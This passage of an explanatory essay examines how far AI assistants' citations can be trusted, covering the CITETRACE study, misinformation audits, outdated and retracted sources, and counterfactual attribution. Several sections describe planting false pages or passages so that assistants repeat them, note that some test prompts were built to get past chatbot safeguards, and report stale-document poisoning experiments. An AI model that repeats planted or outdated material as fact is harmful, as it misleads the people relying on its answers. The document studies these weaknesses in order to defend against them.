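GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the questions and pages and compared each page with the text that cited it. Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure. The first measures support, which the researchers call fidelity. The second measures how well the page's purpose fits the question, so a sales page cited for a plain fact gets 1. The third measures suitability and comes from a fixed grid of subjects and kinds of publisher. Four of the grid's ten rows show how it works.

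| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Of the citations, 30.6% failed on support, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on purpose. About 150,000 citations (19.8%) failed only on suitability, so a support check would have passed them. The suitability failure rate was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law and finance, compared with 21.1% for the rest.

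The published shares imply that citations that passed on support were more likely to come from an unsuitable kind of source than citations that failed on support. By subtraction, about 20.5% of all citations passed on support but failed on suitability. That is about 30% of the 69.4% that passed on support. Among the citations that failed on support, about 22% came from an unsuitable kind of source.

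Two models account for some of this pattern.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on support | 42.3% | 12.3% |
| Failed on suitability | 8.0% | 30.1% |
| Cited an official body | 41.8% | about 12% |
| Cited a blog or social media | 5.3% | 31.8% |

None of the ten models did well on both support and suitability. Haiku ranked first on support but seventh on suitability, while GPT-5 ranked eighth on support and first on suitability. A buyer who saw only one ranking would be badly misinformed about the other.

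The search tool seems to affect the suitability of sources more than the model does. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on support about half as often as its standard model (18.0% against 34.1%), but their suitability rates differed by less than two percentage points. A model that reads more carefully can still cite only the pages the search returned, though it can choose among them. GPT-5 mini used the same search tool as GPT-5 but cited unsuitable sources nearly twice as often.

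### What the scores leave open

The program retrieved only 58.3% of the distinct pages. It missed forums most often, because they tend to block automated visitors, so Seo and colleagues treat the failure rates they report as lower bounds. That is plausible for medicine, where the grid gives forums a 1, but less so for programming, where it gives them a 5. About a quarter of the missing pages were PDFs or office documents, which official bodies and journals often use. The true suitability rate could therefore be higher or lower than 27.1%.

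One small model did all the judging. It agreed well with human annotators on 200 samples for each task, but different verifiers can give very different failure rates for the same citations. The cutoff for failure is also lenient. A claim the page contradicts scores 3 for support, and a claim that drops an important qualifier scores 4, so neither counts as a failure. Only 61.2% of citations were fully supported.

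The contrast between GPT-5 and Haiku may come partly from how the citations were checked. For OpenAI's models, the program took the two sentences before each citation as the claim, and one of them may have been unrelated to the cited page. For Anthropic's models, Seo and colleagues give the unit as a field called "cited_text". In Anthropic's interface, a field with that name holds words extracted from the source. If the judge scored those words, it compared the source with itself, and Haiku's low failure rate would mean little. However, they describe the text they scored as part of the answer, so the field name may just be a loose label. The program also kept at most 50,000 characters of a page, which would put a model that cites long official reports at a disadvantage.

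Seo and colleagues argue that a source has to suit the question, but their grid measures suitability more crudely, by the subject of the page rather than the subject of the question. A lifestyle blog about cooking gets a 4 even if an assistant cites it to a patient who asked about diet and kidney disease. The purpose score does use the question, but only its type, such as a request for a fact or for instructions.

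The paper's most alarming figure is the share of users who encounter at least one misleading citation, given as "up to 96%" in the abstract and up to 90% in the introduction. The detailed results give 96.1% for one of xAI's models and 71.3% for Haiku, the best of the ten models. These are shares of responses, not users, and a response with nine citations is counted even if only one comes from a poor kind of source. The study did not measure whether any reader was misled.

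### Pages published to be cited

CITETRACE covers pages that people wrote for ordinary reasons, but some people publish false pages so that assistants will repeat them. Early in 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, put an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating the ranking, he recalls in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had also invented some traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When the host searched for them during the interview, Google's summary described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

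An answer that cited either page would pass a support check. It would probably pass the suitability grid too, because the grid gives a personal page about food or entertainment a 4.

The trick doesn't always work. A reporter at Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top, and the assistant she tried to fool still named Germain. He suspects that his page had an advantage because several blogs and his own BBC article had repeated the claim. A checker that counts how many pages mention a claim would count the BBC article as supporting evidence, even though the article said the claim was false.

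Germain chose hot dogs because they were harmless. He says he also found assistants repeating a review of a medical product that drew on a company's fake study, and financial advice taken from sponsored articles. He gives no estimate of how common this is.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spreading in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the rise in repeated claims to live web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but gave them unreliable pages to answer from. Part of the rise is due to the chatbots declining fewer questions. Among the questions they answered,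 the rate rose from about 26% to 35%.

The chatbots included in the average differed widely. The Decoder reports that Perplexity went from repeating none of the claims to repeating almost half. In one case, it presented as fact a Russian influence operation's false story about Igor Grosu, a Moldovan politician, and cited social media posts for it. Mistral's chatbot was at 37% in both years, according to Euronews (2025).

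These figures don't estimate how often an ordinary answer is false. NewsGuard picks claims it already knows to be false, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that some of the prompts were designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard also tests each claim in the month it is spreading. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that repeating a test later will often give different results, partly because chatbots start to cite corrections published since then. A chatbot can also repeat a false claim from its training without citing a false page.

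More recent results are better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time in January 2026. Six months later, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half were neutral and half were worded as if the story were true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six popular chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They were less likely than search engines to leave a user with only the false version. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, though they still debunked most of the stories. NPR used no prompts designed to defeat safeguards, so its results can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's earlier ones. Google objected that such questions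 are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context.

An AI answer can attribute a false claim to a reputable source that never published it. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

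Attackers can also plant passages in the document collection that a system searches. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that the system may then cite a passage that exists and was retrieved, but is false.

### One true study out of twenty

A source can also mislead when nothing in it is false. Suppose researchers run twenty careful trials of a supplement that does nothing for joint pain, and each trial has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. The chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If an assistant finds a trial with a positive result, it could write, "A randomized trial found that the supplement reduced joint pain."

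The sentence is true, the quotation is accurate, and a peer-reviewed medical paper gets the highest score for suitability. Readers will wrongly conclude that the supplement works, but the answer never states this, so even a checker that could correctly judge every claim would pass the sentence. If the assistant had written "The supplement reduces joint pain," a check for correctness could have caught the error.

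If the assistant retrieved several of the other trials and ignored them, a checker that reads all the retrieved passages, as CiteEval does, could flag the omission. If the search returned only the positive trial, there may be no sign of the others in the answer or its sources. The wording of a question can make this more likely. If someone asks why the supplement helps joints, the assistant may search for pages about how it helps, which the other nineteen papers don't discuss.

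The checker then has to run its own search with neutral wording, or look for a systematic review, a study that tries to gather all the trials on a question. Both can still miss evidence, because researchers are less likely to publish trials that found no effect. Either method also takes far more work than comparing a sentence with a page, and tests the answer as a whole rather than any one citation.

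### Reddit posts about political claims

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested in *Worse than Zero-shot?* whether retrieving real but unreliable documents makes models' judgments worse. They collected 2,648 statements by American presidential candidates that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated true or false. For each statement, they searched the discussion site Reddit and kept the posts that came up, 16,331 in total. A model then judged whether each statement was true, with or without posts. The researchers warned it that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong.

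GPT-4 classed a post as "supporting" if the post led it to the right verdict, "misleading" if the post led it to the wrong one, and "unrelated" if it found nothing relevant in the post. About 11% were misleading. Zeng and colleagues say that these posts seldom contain outright falsehoods and mostly mislead through framing or omission. In one example, the post describes a different period from the statement. In another, the model treats a user's doubts as evidence.

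The table gives the share of correct verdicts for four of the eight models.

| What the model read | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts | 67.3% | 74.5% | 70.0% | 63.7% |
| The best-matching post | 64.8% | 70.1% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| The five best-matching posts | 65.9% | 68.6% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| Posts labelled misleading | 46.0% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 33.4% |

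Zeng and colleagues chose the posts in the last row because they had misled GPT-4, so the low scores there mainly show that the same posts mislead other models. The middle rows are closer to how a system would actually work. In those rows, every model scored lower with posts than without, by between about half a point and 12 points. Part of the reason may be that the models had memorized some of PolitiFact's published verdicts, which raised their scores when they weren't given posts. A system that searched the whole web would also find newspapers and PolitiFact itself.

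Reading more posts gave models more chances to go wrong. The system retrieved at least one misleading post for 21.3% of statements when it retrieved a single post, and for 44.8% when it retrieved five. A method meant to filter out poor search results didn't help. Llama 2, an older model, got 50.6% correct without posts but 37.2% with this method. The method scores documents for relevance, so it can keep misleading posts that are on topic.

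In a small comparison on 64 statements, two people with little knowledge of politics were more accurate when they read the posts, while two experts were about as accurate either way. Four people are too few to establish how humans compare with models, but their results suggest that the posts contained usable information. The models in the study are also out of date, and NPR's test suggests that newer chatbots are better at discounting unreliable information they find.

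Zeng and colleagues scored verdicts, not citations. But an answer that repeats a post's slant and cites the post will usually pass a support check, because the claim and the post agree.

### Whether vetting the collection is enough

A developer can largely avoid planted pages and obviously unsuitable sources by using a vetted collection instead of the open web. Neither Germain nor a propaganda network can add a page to a hospital's guidelines, as long as the hospital controls who may edit them. Vetting also keeps out the blogs and company pages that made up half of the citations in CITETRACE.

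Reviewing sources for quality protects much less against selective citation. All twenty supplement trials would pass, including the one with the lucky result, because there is nothing wrong with it. An assistant has fewer chances to cite an outlier when its collection is made up of guidelines and systematic reviews rather than individual studies, because specialists have already weighed the studies against each other. The people who vet the collection can also be one-sided. A manufacturer that builds an assistant from its own published trials can vet every paper honestly and still leave out everyone else's.

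The audits of journal citations found that peer-reviewed papers also misreport other papers fairly often. A paper is therefore better evidence for its own measurements than for those it reports from other studies, although both appear in the same vetted document. A developer could have the system trace measurements reported secondhand back to the original study.

Better sources may also be harder to read. GPT-5 cited official bodies and research papers far more often than any model outside OpenAI, but it failed on support more than three times as often as Haiku. If long official documents cause some of those failures, a developer who switches to them will lower *w* and raise *u*. CITETRACE can't show whether this happens, because the models differ in many other ways and the scoring may have favoured Haiku. A controlled test would ask one model the same questions with two collections of sources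 that contain the same facts, one official and one informal.

### Whether the type of source predicts truth

A different objection to the suitability score is that it rates a page by its publisher rather than its accuracy. In one example from Seo and colleagues, someone asks about vitamin A in fish oil. All ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. If the conclusion was right, the blogs did not harm that reader.

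The objection is correct about the 27.1%, which is the share of citations to a kind of source that specialists distrust on that subject. Nobody checked how many of the claims were false. Seo and colleagues did ask 100 specialists, ten for each subject, to rate the grid for themselves, and the specialists' ratings were very close to the published ones. This shows that experts agree on which publishers to trust, but not how much more often those publishers are right.

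Some evidence suggests that the source matters. NPR found that Claude's answers cited state-aligned outlets more often when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. But Wack's finding is about the sources available to the tools, and NPR's covers only one chatbot and a few dozen questions. Neither NPR nor Wack tested the categories in the grid. NPR identified the outlets from lists of named websites, which is more precise than classifying them by type of publisher.

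The type of publisher is an especially unreliable guide when the publisher has a stake in the claim. The grid gives an official body 4 or 5 on every subject, so a government's press release about its own war would pass. Asking how the publisher could know whether the claim is true would be more useful. In NPR's test, ChatGPT did something like this when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had audited them.

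The same question distinguishes between pages that the grid treats alike, such as the county's register of bridges and its tourism page, which both come from an official body. The people who keep the register sent someone to measure Mill Lane, while the figure on the tourism page was probably copied from somewhere else.

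## When the source no longer holds

Suppose a crew resurfaces the road at Mill Lane on 1 March, reducing the headroom under the bridge from 3.2 metres to 3.1. The register still gives the 3.2 metres that the surveyor correctly recorded in 2014. An assistant that cites the register and gives the headroom as 3.2 metres is right in February, but the same answer with the same citation is wrong in April.

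### Three dates

Three dates are easy to confuse here: the date someone wrote the source, the period for which its statement holds, and the date the question is about, which is usually the day the user asks it. If the period starts at *a* and ends at *b*, the source is current for a question about time *t* when:

> *a* ≤ *t* < *b*

This condition does not include the date of writing, which usually gives a fair idea of *a* but little idea of *b*, because authors seldom know when their statements will stop being true. The 2014 survey held for more than eleven years, while a price list that a shop publishes on Monday and replaces on Wednesday holds for two days. A web page written last week can also be out of date from the start if its author copied an old figure.

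Sometimes the older source is the right one. If a van hit the bridge in January and the owner asks in April how much headroom there was, the answer is 3.2 metres, and a newer register would give the wrong figure.

The time *t* in the AIS definition can't serve as this test, because it only determines what the claim means. Having the checker read more of the source doesn't help either. In the earlier example, the register showed that the county had withdrawn its figure, but here the evidence that the figure has expired is in the road crew's records.

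### Correct answers lost to an outdated document

Developers give models documents partly because the models' knowledge goes out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found that GPT-4o correctly answered every question about medical advice that had changed long ago, but only 76% of questions about recent changes. Their main experiment tested the opposite problem, in which the model can give the current answer without help but the document is out of date.

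One dataset contains 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which the answer in official guidance has changed. For example, beta-blockers were once routine after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that use. The dataset has 87 reversals in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a short document supporting each answer.

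Their poisoning rate counts only questions that a model answers correctly without a document. If *E* is the set of those questions, then:

> poisoning rate = (questions in *E* that the model gets wrong after reading the outdated document) / (all questions in *E*)

Leaving out the other questions means that a high rate can't simply reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

In the mildest version, the prompt introduced the old recommendation as retrieved documentation from a given year and gave no instruction about how to use it. On the medical questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its 53 correct answers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lost 37% of its 51. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document over conflicting prior knowledge, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. Developers have good reason to include such an instruction because it discourages models from making things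 up, and Google DeepMind's grounding benchmark uses a similar one.

The table shows the poisoning rates with that instruction and a header calling the document the most current one.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

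The larger models were no safer overall. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from April 2026, answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly by itself. With an outdated document, it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper doesn't state explicitly whether GPT-5.5 was also instructed to follow the document. If it was, some of the medical losses may have come more from following that instruction than from mistaking the advice for current.

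The models' tendency to follow a document also makes retrieval useful. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical document with the current one, six open-weight models each answered 86 or 87 of the 87 questions correctly, including nearly all those they had previously got wrong.

The test is harsher than an ordinary search in one respect, because the model's only document was a single sentence with a year attached. A search engine would often return the newer guidance as well, and a full page might contain signs of its age. But a system that retrieves short passages may well give the model little more than the test did.

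A support check passes a recommendation copied from an outdated document. If the model gives the current recommendation but cites the old document because the search found nothing else, the citation fails the check. A developer who has the system rewrite answers until every citation passes could therefore turn correct answers into wrong ones.

### Stating when a rule ended

In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave four models the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and superseded the second. They then measured the applicability gap:

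> applicability gap = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it is superseded)

The score is 1 for a model that always gives the right answer for the date and 0 for one that ignores the date, whether it always follows the document or never does.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
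| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in all 50 cases when it was given an end date in either format. It switched in 6 cases when it had only the date of the document and the date of the question.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have the dates but don't reliably use them. That seems a little harsh. A model that never learned that a 2015 guideline had changed can't work that out from the guideline's date and the fact that it is now 2026. Once the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Under either interpretation, someone has to supply the end date.

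Asking a model whether a document is outdated is a poor substitute for checking. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked to classify the medical recommendations, it labelled all 87 outdated ones superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. The labels had little influence on its answers either. On 53 questions it could answer correctly without the document, it labelled the old document superseded every time, but still got 35 wrong when told to follow that document.

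Gracia (2026) found a similar effect of labels in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*. The European Union corrects mistakes in its published laws by issuing a corrigendum, a separate notice that gives the right wording but leaves the original publication unchanged. The French version of one directive originally required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two. An answer that says one year and quotes the original would pass a support check against an official legal text.

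Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording for 59 such errors and asked which version applied. They chose the corrected one 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce, and naming the law made no difference. When each version also had its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the corrigendum, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger models almost always did. Gracia acknowledges that the label nearly gives the answer away. The study also needs independent confirmation, because a single AI model wrote the questions and judged the results, several quality controls failed, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools. Still, both experiments suggest that large models will use a clear statement of a source's status when they have one.

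### When a search finds both versions

A collection often contains both the old and new versions of a fact. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *HoH* to test what happens in that case. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found sentences in which a fact had changed. For each sentence, a language model wrote a question with a current and an outdated answer. The researchers also built a search engine that held both old and new versions of the articles.

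| How the search engine ranked articles | Current version among the first five results | Outdated version among the first five results |
|---|---|---|
| By how well the text matched | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| By text match, with a penalty for age | 70.2% | 49.5% |

A search by text alone found the outdated version of an article slightly more often than the current one, which is unsurprising because the two are nearly identical. Penalizing age removed many of the outdated articles, but it also pushed the current version out of the first five results for about 17% of questions. An article that nobody has edited for some time can still be current, but the penalty ranks newer pages on other subjects above it.

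The researchers also tested how well models choose between the versions. Each model received the current passage and two irrelevant ones, with or without the outdated passage. Each passage showed the date of its last edit, and the prompt included the current date and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

| Model | Correct without the outdated passage | Correct with it | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
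|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the models responded that they didn't know. The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order differed by model. Putting the newest passage first raised Llama 70B's accuracy to 88.0% but lowered Qwen's to 40.8%. Putting the oldest first lowered Llama's accuracy to 74.4% and raised Qwen's to 61.7%.

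These models are from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. The old and new passages were also unusually alike, because they came from the same article. On the open web, an outdated claim may appear on many pages in different wording, and Ouyang and colleagues don't claim to have reproduced that.

### Why age is a poor guide

A penalty for age is still the most obvious remedy, and developers can make it more refined than the one in *HoH*. In *Chronofy*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) propose a system, released in July, in which different kinds of facts lose weight at different speeds. The weight of a retrieved fact is:

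> *w* = *q* × *c* × exp(−*β* × Δ)

Here *q* is the reliability of the source, *c* is the system's confidence that the fact is relevant to the question, Δ is the time between the fact and the question, and *β* is how quickly facts of this kind become outdated.

Their opening example is a patient with two blood potassium readings, one from yesterday and one from six months ago. Suppose *q* and *c* are both 1 and *β* is 0.05 per day. Yesterday's reading has a weight of exp(−0.05) ≈ 0.95. The reading from 180 days ago has a weight of exp(−9) ≈ 0.0001, so it will have almost no influence. With this value of *β*, the weight halves about every two weeks.

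The formula suits potassium because potassium levels drift. Syed and colleagues model such a quantity as moving randomly around an average and returning towards it at a rate *κ*. The correlation between a reading and the true value a time Δ later is then exp(−*κ*Δ). The old reading can explain the square of this, exp(−2*κ*Δ), as a share of the later variation, so they set *β* to 2*κ*. A blood type doesn't drift, so its *β* is 0 and the weight of a reading never falls.

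Rules and official figures remain fully valid until someone replaces them, then lose their validity all at once. Exponential decay can therefore describe them only as a group. If authorities replace a certain kind of record at a constant rate *λ*, then exp(−*λ*Δ) is the proportion of records of age Δ that are still in force, but it can't be used to tell which ones.

Suppose the rate for bridge records is 0.1 per year. For a question asked in 2026, a register entry from 2014 with *q* = 1 and *c* = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(−1.2), or 0.27. A month-old post on a drivers' forum with *q* = 0.5 and the same *c* gets 0.45. The system would rank the forum post higher even if the road had not changed since the survey. If the crew had resurfaced the road yesterday, a register entry from last week would still have nearly its full weight.

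The experiments with *Chronofy* show both the uses and the limits of decay. In one, a system predicted political events by ranking possible answers. Its score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. On the larger of two event databases, the score was 0.197 without decay, 0.293 with it, and 0.105 when the system simply favoured the newest events. On hospital records, the best decay rate for diagnoses was zero.

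On 897 questions about the news, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 45.0% correctly with an ordinary search, but 38.1% with one that favoured recent articles. Accuracy rose to 48.8% when the researchers supplied the date each question was about and the search favoured articles close to that date. When a program had to extract the date from the question, accuracy was 45.9%, only slightly more than with the ordinary search.

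Syed and colleagues also tested whether age could help identify wrong answers. They scored each answer by the weight of the oldest or least reliable fact it used. When they compared a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right one scored higher 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They suggest this is because every passage in the test was already relevant, so the scores varied little.

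Reliable dates can still help choose between documents about the same fact. Ahmed and colleagues tried a search that weighted similarity and recency equally, with a small bonus for text containing a statement that it replaced something. With accurate dates, the search lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points but still lost more than half of the previously correct answers. When the dates were wrong, it never chose the current document.

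### Overruled cases

Lawyers have long dealt with sources that lose their authority on a particular day. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the United States Supreme Court held that judges should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled that decision in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but the text of the 1984 opinion is unchanged. If an assistant says today that judges must defer to agencies and quotes *Chevron*, a reader who checks the citation will find that the case exists, the quotation is accurate, and the opinion fully supports the claim, even though the claim is no longer correct.

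Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case is still "good law". *Validate Your Authority* (2026) names the main American ones as Shepard's (in the legal database LexisNexis), KeyCite (Westlaw) and BCite (Bloomberg Law). Their editors read new decisions and record how each one treats the earlier cases it cites. A lawyer who looks up *Chevron* finds *Loper Bright* listed against it, and so learns when and why its rule ended, which the old opinion cannot show.

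A warning in a citator still needs interpretation. A later court may reject only part of a decision or confine it to certain facts. In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that it was not calling into question earlier cases that had relied on *Chevron*, so a lawyer can't discard those cases just because they cite *Chevron*. Someone has to read the later decision and judge which claims the earlier one still supports.

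The developers of a search tool for public defenders had no data on which court decisions had been overturned, so they decided not to search decisions directly. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that appeal courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and describes detecting overturned cases automatically as an unsolved problem. The tool instead searches the defenders' own briefs and guidance, which include alerts about overturned cases. Verma's test of court citations doesn't measure how well models detect overturned cases, because it leaves out overruling.

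Legislation is easier in one respect, since a new act often names the act it replaces. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, records links such as "repeals" and "rendered obsolete by". In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) used these links to create 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one act affects another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory and 97.5% when it could read both acts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 68.0% correctly with both acts. A capable model can therefore work out the status of a law quite well if the search also finds the newer act.

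### Retracted papers

A scientific journal withdraws a paper by publishing a retraction notice. A retracted paper is unreliable evidence for any date, whereas *Chevron*, though overruled, is still the right source for a question about the law in 2010. A retraction is more like the county withdrawing its figure for Mill Lane, except that the notice may be in a separate document.

A retraction doesn't prove that the paper's claims are false. In a large set of retracted papers that Gracia matched to a dataset, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11%, and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarized paper's results may be sound, but the citation should go to the original.

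Models without web access seldom identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual public attention. The models classified between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted, often on the grounds that the text gave no sign of a retraction. They identified the retraction in eight out of nine cases when given the full texts of three other papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:".

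In an earlier study, Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that others had called into question. They submitted each paper 30 times. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or concern.

Tools that search the literature could check a paper's status, but many have not. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five of the papers, according to the blog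 beSpacific, which quotes the same report.

Other tests give mixed results. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times, and DeepSeek only once. A low count may not reflect caution, because a model that fails to find the paper behind a question can't misuse it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay asked several tools about a well-known retracted paper on mentoring. Ai2 ScholarQA and the deep research tools flagged the retraction, while scite Assistant, SciSpace and others summarized the paper without saying it had been retracted. Ai2 ScholarQA had done poorly with the 21 papers, so its success here shows how little a test on one famous paper can establish.

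*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for this problem:

> *R* = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

An answer that openly discusses a retraction loses no points for citing the retracted paper. Because retractions are rare, a system that never checks for them can still have a high average score. A system with one retracted paper among 500 supporting citations scores 0.998. If it answers a question in a field with many fraudulent papers and four of its ten citations are retracted, it scores 0.6 on that question. The paper therefore recommends testing systems on disputed subjects, where the score can distinguish systems that check for retractions from those that don't.

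Checking a paper against a list of retractions is far easier than judging whether it supports a claim. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random from the Retraction Watch database and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a free index of research. OpenAlex marked 392 of those as retracted. Even so, other papers had cited 53% of the 397 at least a year after their retraction.

### Pages that change after the citation

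A source can also change while its address stays the same. Wikipedia changes so often that Ouyang and colleagues could build a set of 96,124 questions from five months of factual edits. A citation that gives only a web address doesn't identify which version of the text was used for the answer. The search engine may have stored one version, the model may have received another, and a checker or reader may later see a third.

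Suppose an assistant cites the county's register when it tells a driver in February that the headroom at Mill Lane is 3.2 metres, and the county changes the entry to 3.1 metres in March. A reader who follows the link in April will think the assistant misquoted the register. Conversely, if the assistant gave an unsupported figure and the county later changed the register to match it, an April check would pass a citation that should have failed in February.

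To avoid this, a system can save a copy of the text the model read, with the time it was fetched. It can also store a hash, a short code computed from the text that will almost certainly change if even one character does. Saving copies isn't always possible. Ahmed and colleagues tried to automatically archive the official pages behind their 87 medical reversals but saved only 39, because the other sites blocked the program or were unavailable.

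A saved copy shows whether the source supported the claim when the system wrote the answer, but it will still show 3.2 metres even if the county has since changed the figure in its register. A checker therefore also has to fetch the live page and compare the two. Many differences will be trivial, such as a corrected spelling or a new menu. Ouyang and colleagues trained a small model to pick out edits that change a fact, and it was right 96.8% of the time on their Wikipedia data.

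An unchanged page may also be out of date. Organizations often publish new guidance at a new address and leave the old file in place, so its hash stays the same for years. Someone then has to record that the new document replaces the old one, as legal editors do for court decisions.

For a vetted collection, the developer can estimate how much it helps to replace outdated sources quickly. Suppose 10% of a hospital's guidelines change each year and the staff take three months on average to replace a changed one. At any moment, about 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5%, of the guidelines are out of date. If the staff take a week, about 0.2% are. The share of citations that are outdated, which contributes to *w* in the developer's bound, could be higher than either figure, because doctors may be especially likely to ask about a treatment just after the advice has changed.

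## Whether the model relied on the source it cites

Replacing an outdated guideline corrects an assistant's answers only if the model relies on the new one, and reliance is a question about causes. Would the model have made the same claim if the source had been missing, or had said something different? A formula in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) covers the case of a missing source. For a document *d* and a claim *c*:

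> counterfactual attribution score = P(*c* | *d* present) − P(*c* | *d* removed)

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. It answers 4 grams and cites the hospital's guideline, which says the same. This figure appeared many times in the model's training data, so the model gives the answer 98% of the time with the guideline and 97% of the time without it (both percentages are invented). The score is 0.01. The claim is true and the guideline supports it, but the model attached the citation to an answer it would almost always have given without the guideline.

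Even with a low score, the model might well follow the new text if the hospital lowered the guideline's limit to 3 grams, just as models abandoned correct answers when they read outdated medical advice. A document can be unnecessary for an answer and still change it, so a tester needs to try altering the document as well as removing it.

A model can get a claim from a source and then choose its citation by a separate process. For example, it could read the dose in the guideline, then look for any document that contains "4 grams" to cite, and it would usually pick the right one. The best-known experiments on post-rationalization test how the model chose the citation, which is easy to confuse with where it got the claim.

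### Planting words to move a citation

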